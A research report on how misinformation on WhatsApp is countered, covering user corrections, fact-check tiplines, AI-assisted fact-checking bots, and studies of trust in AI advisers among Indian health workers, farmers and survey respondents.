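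The researchers varied how much support the second user offered. Some corrections cited an authority, such as the Election Commission for a claim about hacked voting machines, or a fact-checking service, such as Alt News. Others gave no evidence and consisted only of the phrase that became the paper's title. In ThePrint's *Fake news is here to stay. But it can be countered easily*, the researchers report that every kind of correction reduced belief in the rumour, and that the bare expression of doubt did about as well as the others. The published paper differs slightly, reporting that citing a source helped in a minority of cases.

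This is encouraging for anyone who wants to speak up in a family group but has no fact-check to hand. But if people drop a belief because a stranger doubts it, they may drop true beliefs just as easily. The researchers raise this concern in ThePrint, warning that political actors often have reasons to "correct" accurate information.

A later study, *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025), found much weaker effects. The researchers showed real Facebook posts about COVID-19 to 1,000 people in each of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Some of the false posts carried a user's comment calling them false, either alone or with a link to a news organisation's fact-check. In India, a comment with a link lowered belief by 0.16 on a four-point scale. A comment without a link lowered it by 0.08, which could have been due to chance.

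The difference between comments with and without a link was not statistically significant in any of the three countries, or in all three combined, although the estimated effect was about twice as large with a link. The links may have helped slightly. Participants could see the fact-check's headline and publisher but could not open it, so the study did little to test the value of the evidence behind a link.

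### Does it matter who makes the correction?

In both of these studies the person correcting was an unknown user, and only the evidence changed. Chauchard and Badrinathan (2025), in *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation*, came closer to testing the corrector's standing. In 2021 they showed 1,600 Hindus WhatsApp conversations in which a second user corrected a false claim in one of four ways:

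- by stating that it was wrong
- by adding a verse on truth or slander from Hindu scripture
- by adding such a verse in a chat whose name marked it as a Hindu group
- by adding such a verse in a chat named for the BJP, Modi's Hindu nationalist party

A fifth group of participants read a chat about a neutral topic such as sport. Everyone then judged whether each headline in a set was true.

For conspiracy theories about COVID-19, all four corrections improved people's judgements. The verse alone did best, improving them by about 16%, and was the only version that clearly beat the plain correction. For false medical claims, such as that homeopathy cures COVID-19, the plain correction and the verse alone both failed. Corrections from inside a Hindu or BJP group did improve people's judgements, though not by significantly more than the plain correction.

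A correction from people's own side may therefore help with beliefs they grew up with. The evidence is thin, because the two group versions also contained the verse and a reminder to check claims before posting, and any of these could have made the difference. On conspiracy theories about the Muslim minority, the religious corrections did no better than the plain one.

Chauchard and Badrinathan also say they wanted to change which beliefs people express, whether or not people privately hold them. That could be valuable in itself in a village chat, since some of Banaji and Bhat's interviewees kept quiet out of respect for the sender. But none of these experiments took place in a real group, where the person posting the rumour might be an uncle or the head of the council.

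These studies also provide little evidence about sources that people distrust. The vigilantism experiment cited several channels at once, partly to avoid depending on the reputation of any one of them, and Indian respondents who rated the three named channels gave them between 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5. Altay and colleagues found that corrections worked about equally well whether or not people trusted the news, which suggests that distrust may matter less than one would expect. But the posts in that study were about COVID-19, and the fact-checks came from news organisations. Nobody in these studies received a correction based only on the word of the police.

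## Fact-checks delivered by WhatsApp

Outside an experiment, people who receive a rumour see a fact-check only if they look for one or happen to come across it. Fact-checkers reach WhatsApp users mainly by replying to claims that people forward to their tiplines and by sending fact-checks to subscribers who have not asked about a particular claim.

A tipline's answer can fail at four stages. People have to ask about the claim, receive an answer while it still matters, believe it, and pass it on to others who saw the rumour. The losses multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the people who see a rumour ask about it, 60% of those get an answer in time, 70% of those believe it, and 30% of the believers pass it on:

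0.05 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.0063

Out of 1,000 people who saw the rumour, about six would pass on the correction. That number would rise to nine if everyone who received the answer believed it, and to about thirteen if twice as many people asked. Getting more people to ask may therefore achieve more than making a correction more convincing.

### From a forwarded claim to a reply

Fact-checkers advertise a tipline number. When someone forwards a message to it, software searches for the same claim among those the fact-checkers have already examined. For text, one method uses a language model to convert each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists, and then scores how close two lists are.

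Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues (2021), in *Tiplines to Combat Misinformation on Encrypted Platforms*, used this method with a threshold of 0.9 to group messages sent to an Indian tipline. A journalist examined three messages from each of 559 groups, and in 98% of the groups all three contained the same claim. Software can therefore often recognise a rumour after people have reworded it.

If the software finds a match, the user gets the existing fact-check at once. Otherwise a person has to investigate. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) describes how this worked at Ekta, a consortium of six Indian fact-checking organisations. Staff consulted government portals, academics and doctors, and the tipline sent the user the verdict when it was ready.

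Some tipline users wrote again after a short time, apparently unaware that a person was doing the work. Others asked for the capital of India or wanted to join a news group. They were already treating the tipline much as people now treat an AI assistant. In a post quoted in Nieman Lab's *Rest of World retracts an article criticizing WhatsApp misinformation tip lines* (2024), Ruby Dhingra, managing editor of the fact-checker Newschecker, objected that fact-checkers never meant tiplines to answer every query immediately.

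### Coverage and delay in Indian elections

Kazemi and colleagues studied Checkpoint, a tipline that operated during India's 2019 general election as part of a research project commissioned by WhatsApp. It received about 88,000 text messages and 34,655 different images. The researchers compared these with what was circulating in large public WhatsApp groups:

- Of the images shared at least 100 times in the groups, 67% also reached the tipline.
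- Of the text messages shared more than 100 times, 23% did.
- Published fact-checks from the same period matched only 10% of the most shared texts.

Among the most-shared 10% of images, about 80% reached the tipline before they appeared in the public groups.

These figures show that tiplines are good at finding rumours, but they are a poor guide to how many people ask. An image counts as covered if one person forwards it, even if thousands of others see it and never contact a fact-checker. The study did not measure what happened to the replies. Three of its five researchers worked for Meedan, which made the tipline's software.

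Among items that appeared in both the public groups and the tipline, 39% of image shares and 32% of text shares in the groups came after someone had sent the item to the tipline. A warning label could have prevented at most those later shares, and only if fact-checkers had reached a verdict immediately.

Shahi and Hale examined 580 text claims that 451 people sent to the Ekta tiplines in English, Hindi and Telugu between March and May 2021. Fact-checkers took about three days on average to publish an answer. They finished 94% within four days, but some claims took weeks. Telugu claims took 3.2 days, compared with 2.15 for English ones.

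A fact-check that took three days would have been fast enough to debunk the videos that circulated for weeks before the Rainpada killings, but far too slow on the morning of the killings.

This average leaves out claims that fact-checkers never processed. Staff gave 384 of the 580 claims a label that was neither true nor false, such as out of scope, inconclusive or needing more information. In this report's terms, "out of scope" is closest to a refusal and "inconclusive" to an abstention. Of the 196 claims that received a clearer verdict, 58 were true. People evidently use tiplines to confirm warnings as well as to debunk them, so a service that only looked for falsehoods would fail many of its users.

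### Three field experiments

Messages sent to subscribers don't depend on people asking for information. Bowles, Larreguy and Liu (2020), in *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp*, tested such messages in Zimbabwe early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when trust in the government was low. They worked with Kubatana, a civic group with about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers. In the first week, Kubatana sent a message explaining how the virus spread and why social distancing mattered. In the second week, it sent one debunking a fake cure.

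Kubatana sent each message to a random half of its 133 mailing lists on Monday and to the rest on Saturday. It surveyed everyone on Thursday, so the Saturday group served as a comparison but still received the information. The Monday group's share of correct answers to questions about the message was about 7 percentage points higher (0.26 standard deviations).

The researchers also used a list experiment to measure how many people broke the lockdown by visiting friends or relatives, since few might admit it. Some respondents saw a list of four harmless activities, and others saw the same four plus such a visit. Everyone reported only how many of the activities they had done, so the difference between the two lists' average counts gives the share who made a visit. That share was an estimated 37% among people still waiting for the message and 7% among those who had received it.

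A 30-point fall after one message is surprisingly large, and the true effect may be much smaller. The survey drew only 868 responses, which the researchers divided among four groups, and subtracting one average from another adds uncertainty. Only 2% of subscribers answered in the first week and 1% in the second. Response rates were similar in both groups, so the comparison is fair for those who answered, but they may have been Kubatana's most engaged readers.

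Three of the same researchers worked with Kevin Croke and John Marshall on a longer study in South Africa. It involved 8,947 adult Facebook users, according to J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*. *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary* (Bowles et al., 2022) reports that the fact-checking organisation Africa Check sent about 4,500 of them text messages or versions of a podcast. These participants received three fact-checks every two weeks for six months.

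The Duke Center for International Development's *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* reports that participants became better at recognising false political and health claims they had not seen before, especially if the researchers had paid them to follow the fact-checks. EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight* adds that they were less willing to share social media content and doubted it more. This added doubt is useful only if it falls mainly on false content. Short texts and a podcast that used empathetic language had the largest effects.

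Badrinathan's *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* reports the third experiment, which tested whether people in the Indian state of Bihar could learn to check claims themselves. It involved 1,224 people during the 2019 election campaign. Those in the treatment groups received about an hour of media-literacy training in person, with nothing delivered by WhatsApp. On average, the training did not significantly improve their ability to identify false stories. Supporters of the ruling party became worse at spotting false stories that suited their side. PoliSciData, a site for teaching political analysis, relates this to motivated reasoning, in which people judge a claim by whether they want it to be true.

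### Why the results differ

| | Zimbabwe | South Africa | Bihar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | One message in each of two weeks | Six months | About one hour |
| Format | WhatsApp text | WhatsApp text or podcast | Training in person |
| Link to the sender | Already subscribed | Joined through the study | Visited for the study |
| Skill tested | Recalling facts from the message | Recognising new false claims | Judging election-period stories |

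Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. Remembering a fact three days after reading it is easier than judging an unfamiliar story, so the Zimbabwean result does not show that one message is more effective than an hour of training. People trained in Bihar also had to apply a general skill during an election, when many had a reason to believe claims that favoured their party.

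Repeated lessons seem to help people judge claims for themselves. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) tested a four-month school curriculum with about 13,500 adolescents in 583 villages in Bihar. The pupils became better at judging health claims, and the improvement was still present four months later. They also became better at judging political claims, which the lessons had not covered, and their parents improved too. But the pupils were younger than the participants in an earlier, shorter course in Bihar, learned alongside their friends and had lessons backed by a state agency, so repetition may not explain all of the improvement.

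The South African results on payment and format suggest that attention is a large part of the problem. Paying people to follow a fact-check gives them a reason to open the message, though it doesn't strengthen the evidence in it. A short text also takes less effort to read than a long one. But organisations that send more messages to hold people's attention may lose it. Kubatana tripled its usual output during the study, and the number of survey replies halved between the first week and the second. Four people unsubscribed, which was unusual for the group.

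The effect of prior trust is harder to assess because none of these experiments varied the sender. Kubatana's subscribers had chosen to hear from a human rights group, and Bowles, Larreguy and Liu warn against applying the result to other Zimbabweans. Respondents said they most trusted international organisations for information about COVID-19 on WhatsApp, with local civic groups a close second. A direct test would send the same message to two randomly assigned groups, one in Kubatana's name and the other in the health ministry's.

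Trust may also affect whether people pass a correction on. Shahi and Hale cite research by Pasquetto and colleagues (2022) in which WhatsApp users often reshared a correction when it came from someone close to them. Users seldom have that kind of relationship with a fact-checker in their contact list.

### Local volunteers in Kenya's Tana Delta

A national tipline cannot easily find out whether kidnappers are active near one village. The Sentinel Project, a Canadian organisation, designed a service for such local questions in the Tana Delta, in eastern Kenya. Massacres there in 2012 and 2013 had killed an estimated 170 people from two ethnic groups, the Orma, who mostly herd cattle, and the Pokomo, who mostly farm. The area had no radio station of its own, and residents often knew little about the people in villages within sight of their own. *Una Hakika* (Boyd, Green and colleagues, 2015)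 is the project's own account of its first two years.

Una Hakika (Swahili for "Are you sure?") began in October 2013. It relied mainly on text messages and phone calls because smartphones were uncommon. Residents reported rumours, and staff ranked them by criteria such as their connection to possible violence. Staff then asked people who were likely to know, such as the police, a local organisation or one of 200 trained volunteers from the different communities. They used more than one source where they could.

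If people in one village reported a rumour that a second village was under attack, staff replied only to the village that had reported it, because subscribers in a third village might have noticed the alarming part and missed the denial. If a dangerous rumour proved true, staff sometimes delayed the reply while tempers cooled, and they explained how small the incident had been. Delay is risky because people who learn the truth elsewhere may conclude that the service hid it from them.

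One case in August 2015 began with a missing fisherman. Over five days, reports about him came in from ten villages, spreading roughly along the roads and river crossings. He turned out to be dead, apparently murdered. Local officials used Una Hakika to tell people what had happened and to call for calm, which they could not have done through a service that only debunked rumours.

Una Hakika did fairly well at getting people to ask it questions. It gained 1,591 subscribers, about one in fifteen of the area's adult mobile phone users, and carried out 369 investigations and interventions in two years. In the final survey, 10.2% of respondents named it as the source they trusted most, behind radio at 31.3% and television at 12.4%. When militants attacked a police station in July 2014, residents reported it to Una Hakika several hours before telling the authorities. By the project's count, subscribers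 shared its updates with an average of 30 other people.

Boyd and colleagues describe residents who tried to exploit this trust by spreading false reports, either to send police against a rival village or to get officers posted near their own. In March 2015, reports of strangers planting bombs near the Pokomo village of Ngao led to a new police camp there. In a later report, someone from Kipao, a rival Orma village, accused the government of siding with Ngao.

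Ethnic violence fell during the project, but the evidence does not show that Una Hakika caused this. The government had sent a large security force, and there was no comparison area. The project surveyed the same twelve villages in 2014 and 2015, but in some, respondents volunteered at a meeting called by the chief. Interviewers also used the first survey to recruit subscribers, which may have made later answers more favorable. Boyd and colleagues caution against inferring cause and effect from the changes.

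A later project using the same software was funded from 2020 to 2022 and had reached over 27,000 subscribers by the end of that period, according to Humanitarian Grand Challenge's *The Sentinel Project Case Study* (2025).

### Tiplines that reply with generative AI

Several fact-checkers now use generative AI to write replies, mainly to shorten the wait. Aos Fatos, a Brazilian outlet, launched FátimaGPT on WhatsApp, Telegram and the web in November 2023. Its earlier bot matched keywords and returned a link. The new one searches Aos Fatos's archive for relevant paragraphs and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer and lists the articles (Nieman Lab, *This Brazilian fact-checking org uses a ChatGPT-esque bot to answer reader questions*, 2024). This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes invented answers less likely because the model works from fact-checked text,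 but it does not rule them out, since the model can still misread a paragraph or combine two that do not belong together.

Users often test FátimaGPT for bias by asking the same question about President Lula and then his rival Jair Bolsonaro. They evidently don't assume that a machine is neutral, and a private chat lets them repeat the test as often as they like.

Other services differ in what they do when the archive has no answer:

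- The Quint, an Indian news site, has a WhatsApp bot that draws on about 200 recent stories in English and Hindi. It alerts journalists to questions it cannot answer. It does not accept images or video, so a villager could not have sent it the footage that circulated around Rainpada, but The Quint has kept its old tipline for suspicious messages.
- Verify, a Syrian fact-checker, has a bot that searches its Arabic archive and can fall back on approved outlets such as Reuters. It transfers users to a person when it reaches its limits, according to JournalismAI's *Verify*.
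- Cofacts, a volunteer project in Taiwan, uses AI to point out suspicious parts of a rumour and suggest ways to check them, as reported by 何, in *【Global Fact 11】生成式AI助力 打造更強查證聊天機器人*. This gives the user something to work with before anyone has reached a verdict.

It is unclear how many such services exist. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations and found that 53.3% had built AI into their work. Only 14.6% used it for audience engagement, which includes more than answering questions. A lack of money may limit further growth, since about three-quarters described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

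Fact-checkers are also pooling their archives. In June 2025 a group of them announced the Global Fact-Check Chatbot. RoundCheck, a Nigerian outlet, reported that it would draw on work from 58 countries. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *Global Fact-Check Bot*, describes it as a tool for fact-checkers "and eventually all citizens".

The organisations that run these bots mostly check them themselves. In the first weeks of testing, Aos Fatos judged 94% of the answers it analysed to be adequate and found no factual errors. The other 6% failed to give an answer that was in the archive. Horsbrugh reports in *Aos Fatos using GenAI to surface verified information audiences need* that FátimaGPT also shows when its sources were published and has a button for reporting mistakes. In the Philippines, VERA Files reported that 82% of respondents in a trial of its website chatbot would recommend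 it, but people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

Error reports have a similar weakness, because users can report only the mistakes they notice. An independent test would need outside graders and a sample of real questions, including many about new local rumours that no archive covers. On those questions, the graders would have to count a confident verdict as a failure and a prompt transfer to a journalist as a success.

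## Why people interviewed in India accepted AI decisions

Users who assume that an AI system is right have little reason to look for its mistakes or report them. For *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459, and found that people were ready to make this assumption. In the survey, 79.2% accepted AI decisions.

Most earlier research on how people deal with AI came from places where many people are sceptical of it. Kapania and colleagues wanted to study a country where people associate AI with getting ahead. They concluded that AI in India had an authority that did not depend on good evidence of what it could do.

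### From algorithmic authority to AI authority

The idea of "algorithmic authority" began with search engines and Wikipedia. Clay Shirky, in *The emergence of algorithmic authority*, used the phrase to describe people's decision to rely on an automatic process that draws on sources of mixed quality, "without any human standing beside the result" to vouch for it. He thought this authority developed in stages. Individuals come to trust a tool that combines unvetted sources because it gives good results. Then they notice that their friends trust it too. After that, the group settles questions by looking them up there.

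On this account, an assistant could gain authority in a village even if no resident had tested it much, as long as everyone knew that their neighbours relied on it. Shirky added that authority comes in degrees, from good enough to settle a bet in a bar to good enough to cite in a dissertation, and that most of the uses he knew of were closer to settling a bet.

Lustig and Nardi (2015), in *Algorithmic Authority*, widened the idea to include behavior, defining it as the legitimate power of algorithms to direct human action and to affect which information people consider true. They studied users of Bitcoin, a digital currency that relies on a shared public ledger instead of a bank. Their October 2013 survey, posted on two Bitcoin forums, drew 510 responses, and they interviewed 22 of the respondents the following spring.

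Many of these users had turned to Bitcoin because they distrusted banks and governments. One former bank employee thought banks did not act in people's interest. Another user, in Argentina, asked his American employer to pay him in bitcoin because the official exchange rate was poor. But they did not trust the software blindly. Most interviewees often spent two or three hours a day reading about Bitcoin or talking to other users, partly to learn which services were honest. In February 2014 the largest exchange, MtGox, collapsed with about $480 million in bitcoin missing, and interviewees said it had needed more human oversight.

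Bitcoin users are an unusual group (96% of the survey's respondents were men), and people who distrust banks are more likely to start using an alternative. The study therefore shows that distrust and reliance on an algorithm can occur together, but not that distrust makes people in general more willing to rely on one.

Kapania and colleagues changed the definition in two ways. They added that people grant AI its power without adequate evidence of what the system can do, whereas anyone with the skill could read Bitcoin's code. They also left out the power to affect what people consider true. This matters for rumours, because a parent who asks whether kidnappers are nearby wants to know if it's true before deciding what to do.

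### Sources of authority outside the system

Kapania and colleagues traced much of AI's authority to factors other than how well any particular system performed. One was people's experience of corrupt or discriminatory institutions, which led them to expect fairer treatment from a machine.

That expectation can be reasonable, since even an imperfect system may treat applicants more fairly than a loan officer who takes bribes. But an applicant would be wrong to believe that the system is nearly always right or cannot discriminate. A system trained on the loan officer's past decisions may have the same prejudices, and the applicant has no way to see this.

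Optimistic public talk about AI also contributed to people's acceptance of its decisions. People who mostly hear of AI as a sign of progress may believe a system has abilities that nobody has shown them. Earlier experience with technology had a similar effect. Someone whose phone has always given correct directions may expect software to diagnose an illness just as well, although success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other.

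The last source of acceptance was a lack of human alternatives. A person with no doctor within reach may accept an AI's advice without thinking highly of it, because the alternative is no advice. This acceptance has nothing to do with distrust, since the same person might trust a doctor completely. More doctors would reduce it, while less corruption would reduce the acceptance that comes from bad experiences with officials. The interviews suggest that both kinds exist but cannot show how much each contributes to the 79.2%.

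Some interviewees regarded human involvement in an AI decision as interference. This makes sense if officials are the problem, because human review would put an official back in charge. The interviewees' view is awkward for designers, who often propose such review as a safeguard.

### Faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude

Kapania and colleagues describe four attitudes that AI authority produced in users. The first, expressed in the paper's title, is faith that the system is right. The others are forgiveness of its errors, self-blame for those errors, and gratitude for the system despite its faults.

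Suppose a lending app wrongly turns down a woman who could have repaid the loan, and she does not complain. She may trust the app and conclude that she was a bad risk. If she realises that the app made a mistake, she may forgive it because she expects the new technology to improve. She may also blame herself for filling in the form badly, or feel grateful that the app considered her at all when the local bank would not have.

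Kapania and colleagues call these attitudes of vulnerability. Such attitudes make people more tolerant of failures, which exposes them to harm that may be irreversible. Developers may also mistake a lack of complaints for a sign that the system works, so the researchers want companies to reconsider how they measure success in India.

With a rumour, faith is probably the most dangerous of the four, since a user who forgives an error has at least noticed it. Self-blame could also do harm, because a villager who knows the accused man is harmless might doubt it if an assistant's answer contradicted him.

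### Does distrust explain the acceptance?

The survey's main weakness is that the researchers recruited only people who had heard of AI. Those who had not may well be poorer, older or more rural, and nobody knows whether they would have been as accepting. Sampling error is a smaller concern. If the 459 respondents had been a random sample of Indians, the margin of error on the 79.2% would be about four percentage points either way.

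The study also had no comparison country, so it cannot show that Indians accept AI more readily than others do. Testing that would require surveys in several countries. The study does not isolate the effect of distrust either. People who said they preferred a machine to a corrupt official gave a believable reason, but people who trust officials might accept AI just as often for other reasons.

The fieldwork took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and concerned decisions more than factual answers. Respondents who accepted AI decisions were probably not thinking of a system they could question in conversation. Accepting a decision also differs from believing a claim, because an applicant may go along with a decision they think is wrong.

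*Where Information Comes From*, a more recent study by CNTI, a US research centre on news and technology, deals directly with factual answers. It draws on interviews with people in India and the United States who use chatbots for news. They often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, as a person would, and that its answer therefore reflected them accurately. This resembles the faith that Kapania and colleagues describe, but interviewees in both countries shared the assumption, which suggests that it does not depend on conditions peculiar to India.

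### A WhatsApp assistant for health workers

The best evidence on how people in India use an AI assistant at work comes from a trial in the state of Rajasthan from May to August 2024. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (*ASHABot*, 2024) gave a WhatsApp assistant to 20 ASHAs, the women who provide basic health services in Indian villages. The government gives ASHAs three or four weeks of initial training and pays them by the task. Fifteen of the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs also took part.

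ASHABot searched government guidelines and training handbooks, and the language model GPT-4 wrote an answer from the results. When the search found nothing, ASHABot replied that it did not know and passed the question to the supervisors. Before the trial, two doctors on the project checked samples of its answers and rated their accuracy at 94% and 85%.

Before trusting the assistant, the workers asked it questions they already knew the answers to. They sometimes checked its other replies with supervisors, doctors or handbooks, but checked less as its answers proved correct. They therefore had more evidence for their trust than AI authority, as Kapania and colleagues define it, requires. That evidence was still incomplete, because an assistant that does well on familiar handbook questions may do worse on the unusual ones a worker most needs to ask.

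Replies of "I don't know" also raised trust. ASHABot gave this reply to 264 questions, about 16% of the clinical ones, and workers took this to mean that any answer it did give was correct. Some of those answers were wrong, however. Supervisors served as the human backup, but they agreed on an answer to only 19 of the 264 questions, and their answers took more than two days on average to reach the worker who had asked.

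Several of the sources Kapania and colleagues identified appear here too. Supervisors were busy and often in another village, and some had scolded workers for not knowing basic facts. During a crowded session, one worker had given two babies each other's vaccines. She asked ASHABot what to do, something she would not have asked a nurse or doctor, and was relieved to learn that the babies could have the missed vaccines the next month.

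Workers said they were more inclined to believe ASHABot when it disagreed with a supervisor. They had seen supervisors make mistakes, including one who gave a pregnant woman a deworming drug three months too early. They also trusted ASHABot because its welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner. "Whatever the government says is correct," one worker said. These women trusted the government even though they doubted particular people in its health service, so general distrust of institutions cannot explain their trust in ASHABot.

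That trust was also conditional. ASHABot's most active user believed that people should take iron tablets at night after food. ASHABot correctly recommended taking them in the morning on an empty stomach, but she checked with her supervisor, who shared her mistaken belief, and she kept to it.

In one case, ASHABot helped a health worker counter a rumour. Two women in a village feared that a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile. The health worker asked ASHABot, explained its answer to them and showed it to them on her phone. Both came for the injection the next morning. This is one worker's story, and the women knew her, so ASHABot's answer may be only part of the reason they came.

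Ramjee and colleagues interviewed only workers who had asked at least ten questions, which left out two of the 20. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about people who try an assistant and give it up. Some workers also thought a person was writing the replies, so not all of their trust was in AI.

### The same advice in four voices

ASHABot's answers were mostly right, so the trial could not show how often workers would follow wrong ones. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested this with 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan who had never used such an assistant. Each looked at four mock-ups of a WhatsApp exchange and said whether she would follow the advice. Half the answers were wrong. Two questions were routine, such as when to give a vaccine, and two were harder in practice, such as what to do when a woman wants to give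 birth in hospital but her family objects.

On routine questions the workers followed 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent. On the harder questions they followed 61.7% of the wrong answers.

The researchers also varied who seemed to be speaking. A neutral version gave only the information. Another reported what most ASHAs in the area did, a third used a story about a fellow ASHA, and the last was worded as if it came from the health department.

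| Voice | Times preferred, out of 61 | Wrong answers followed, routine questions | Wrong answers followed, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 | 57.1% | 80.0% |
| Story about a fellow ASHA | 53 | 90.0% | 100% |
| Health department | 11 | 9.1% | 7.1% |

The workers liked the colleague's story best and the official voice least, yet they followed almost none of the wrong advice given in the official voice. They still followed about 90% of its correct answers. Some said that its stiff tone slowed them down and made them compare the advice with their training.

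When the message included the story about a colleague, some workers doubted themselves instead. One read that a child who misses the measles-rubella vaccine at nine months should not have it later. She had never heard this, but the message said that another ASHA had given the same advice, so she thought it might be a new rule and that she had missed the training on it. Her reaction resembles the self-blame that Kapania and colleagues describe, though she deferred to a supposed colleague rather than to a machine.

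The differences are striking but rest on few answers. The 9.1% represents one of 11 wrong answers being followed, and the 100% represents 16 out of 16. The researchers assigned questions at random without balancing them perfectly across the voices, so some voices may have had easier questions, which could explain part of the gap. A worker who agrees with a mock-up might also still check before treating a child.

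The result may not apply to people without medical training. An ASHA has studied the department's rules and can check a false statement in the department's name against them, but a villager who reads a false police statement about kidnappers has nothing similar to check it against. If the villager trusts the police, the official voice could make the error more convincing.

### Farmers' reasons for trusting advice

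Farmers also have few experts to ask. India has less than one agricultural adviser for every 750 farmers, and Kenya less than one for every 1,000, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers five AI services that farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar reached by phone, WhatsApp or an app.

A survey of more than 800 users found high satisfaction with the services. Their average net promoter score was 60. This score is the percentage of users who rate their likelihood of recommending a service at 9 or 10 out of 10, minus the percentage who rate it at 6 or below. Other digital services for farmers had scored 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya. Farmers who would not recommend a service mainly complained of incomplete or irrelevant answers. Half of those who had not acted on the advice blamed a lack of money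 or supplies, so following it did not always depend on trust.

The survey measured satisfaction, not whether the advice was right, so it cannot show whether the farmers trusted the advice too much. The farmers surveyed were also unusually educated, with 30% holding a degree or similar qualification. Collis and colleagues plan to measure effects on harvests and incomes next.

A small study in Ghana conflicts with the view that human involvement is interference. In *Pezego-HITL* (2026), 36 farmers answered questions about an app in which an agricultural officer checks the AI's draft advice before it reaches them. They strongly agreed that knowing about this check increased their trust, and they valued a button for calling the officer. The paper concludes that fully automated advice is less credible, but it cannot establish this from a questionnaire with no comparison group. Still, the answers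 suggest that people who want an official kept out of a loan decision may welcome one who checks advice on their crops. The difference may be whether the official has anything to gain from them.

*Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that explains readings from soil sensors. Farmers trusted it because its advice was specific to their land and matched their intuition and what they could see in the field. Relying on this agreement is somewhat protective for farmers, because they can often tell from the crop whether the advice was good. A parent who asks about kidnappers rarely has anything comparable to check, and may trust an answer simply because it matches what the neighbours already fear.

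## Surveys of trust in institutions and trust in AI

Some of the people whom Kapania and colleagues interviewed in India preferred a machine to a corrupt official. If many people reason this way, those who distrust institutions should trust AI more than other people do, as the substitution hypothesis predicts. The spillover hypothesis predicts instead that people who distrust institutions will tend to distrust AI as well. One possible reason is that people who trust the government and the courts expect those institutions to keep AI companies in check. Another is that some people may be more trusting by temperament, of institutions and AI alike.

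Each hypothesis could be true of different people in the same country. If the two effects were equally strong, a survey would find no link between trust in institutions and trust in AI, even though distrust had changed many people's views of AI.

"Trusting AI more" can mean trusting it more than before or more than an institution. A woman who loses faith in the police may start to rank an AI assistant above them without believing the assistant any more than before. That could change whether she asks the police or the assistant about a rumour, but it would not by itself make her trust the assistant more than it deserves.

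### Chatbots and elected officials

The best-known figures in favour of substitution come from the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, a series of online sessions in which people answer questions about AI. The fourth round, in 2025, had 1,052 participants in 68 countries. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58% of participants said they trusted their AI chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% said this of elected officials.

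These are two separate ratings, but some summaries report them as a comparison that each participant made. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* states that 58% of people trust chatbots more than elected representatives, which the two totals do not show. If everyone who trusted officials also trusted their chatbot, only 30% trusted the chatbot and not the officials. That share would reach 58% only if nobody trusted both. Some people who trusted both, or neither, may also have trusted one more than the other, but this cannot be determined from the totals.

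One of the project's questions directly compared AI with government representatives, though it was about decisions rather than trust. About 37% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives could. That is a large minority, but it does not support the claim that most people prefer AI to their representatives.

The 58% figure also varies between publications. The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combines three survey rounds from March to August 2025 and reports that 50% of respondents trust their chatbot. Agnew, the project's research director, gives 56.6% and reports that another 15.5% distrust theirs.

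The project recruits participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The Collective Intelligence Project describes its sample as stratified and representative, but a sample can match the world's population in age and sex and still leave out everyone who is offline. People who do paid tasks on a website probably also use chatbots more than their neighbours do. About 1,000 people across some 70 countries averages roughly 15 per country, far too few to describe opinion in India or Kenya.

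The wording probably also favours chatbots, because people choose their chatbot and can stop using it, whereas they may have voted against their representative. People can also trust a chatbot to act in their interest without expecting it to know whether kidnappers are nearby.

Participants trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. Their trust in chatbots did not extend to the companies that make them, which Agnew reports that 34.6% trusted and 36.9% distrusted. These totals cannot test the substitution hypothesis because they do not show whether the people who distrusted officials were the ones who trusted their chatbot. Other researchers could check this with the data the project publishes.

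### Trust in news from chatbots

People report much less trust in AI when surveys ask about news. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 20% of respondents trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted news in general (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026). Trust in news from chatbots was 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who do not. The overall figure is low mainly because most people do not use chatbots. The survey cannot show whether using chatbots makes people trust them or whether people who already trust them are more likely to start using them.

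In markets where more people trust news from chatbots, more people use them for news. Trust and use are more closely related for chatbots than for social media. The Reuters Institute suggests that people ask chatbots for news on purpose, but often come across news on social media while doing something else there. This pattern concerns trust in chatbots themselves, so it does not show whether distrust of journalists leads people to use chatbots.

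Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news every week, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Only 1% of all respondents call AI their main source of news. These figures are some evidence that people who use chatbots for news have not given up on the news. Yet people who follow the news closely can still distrust particular newspapers and want help judging them.

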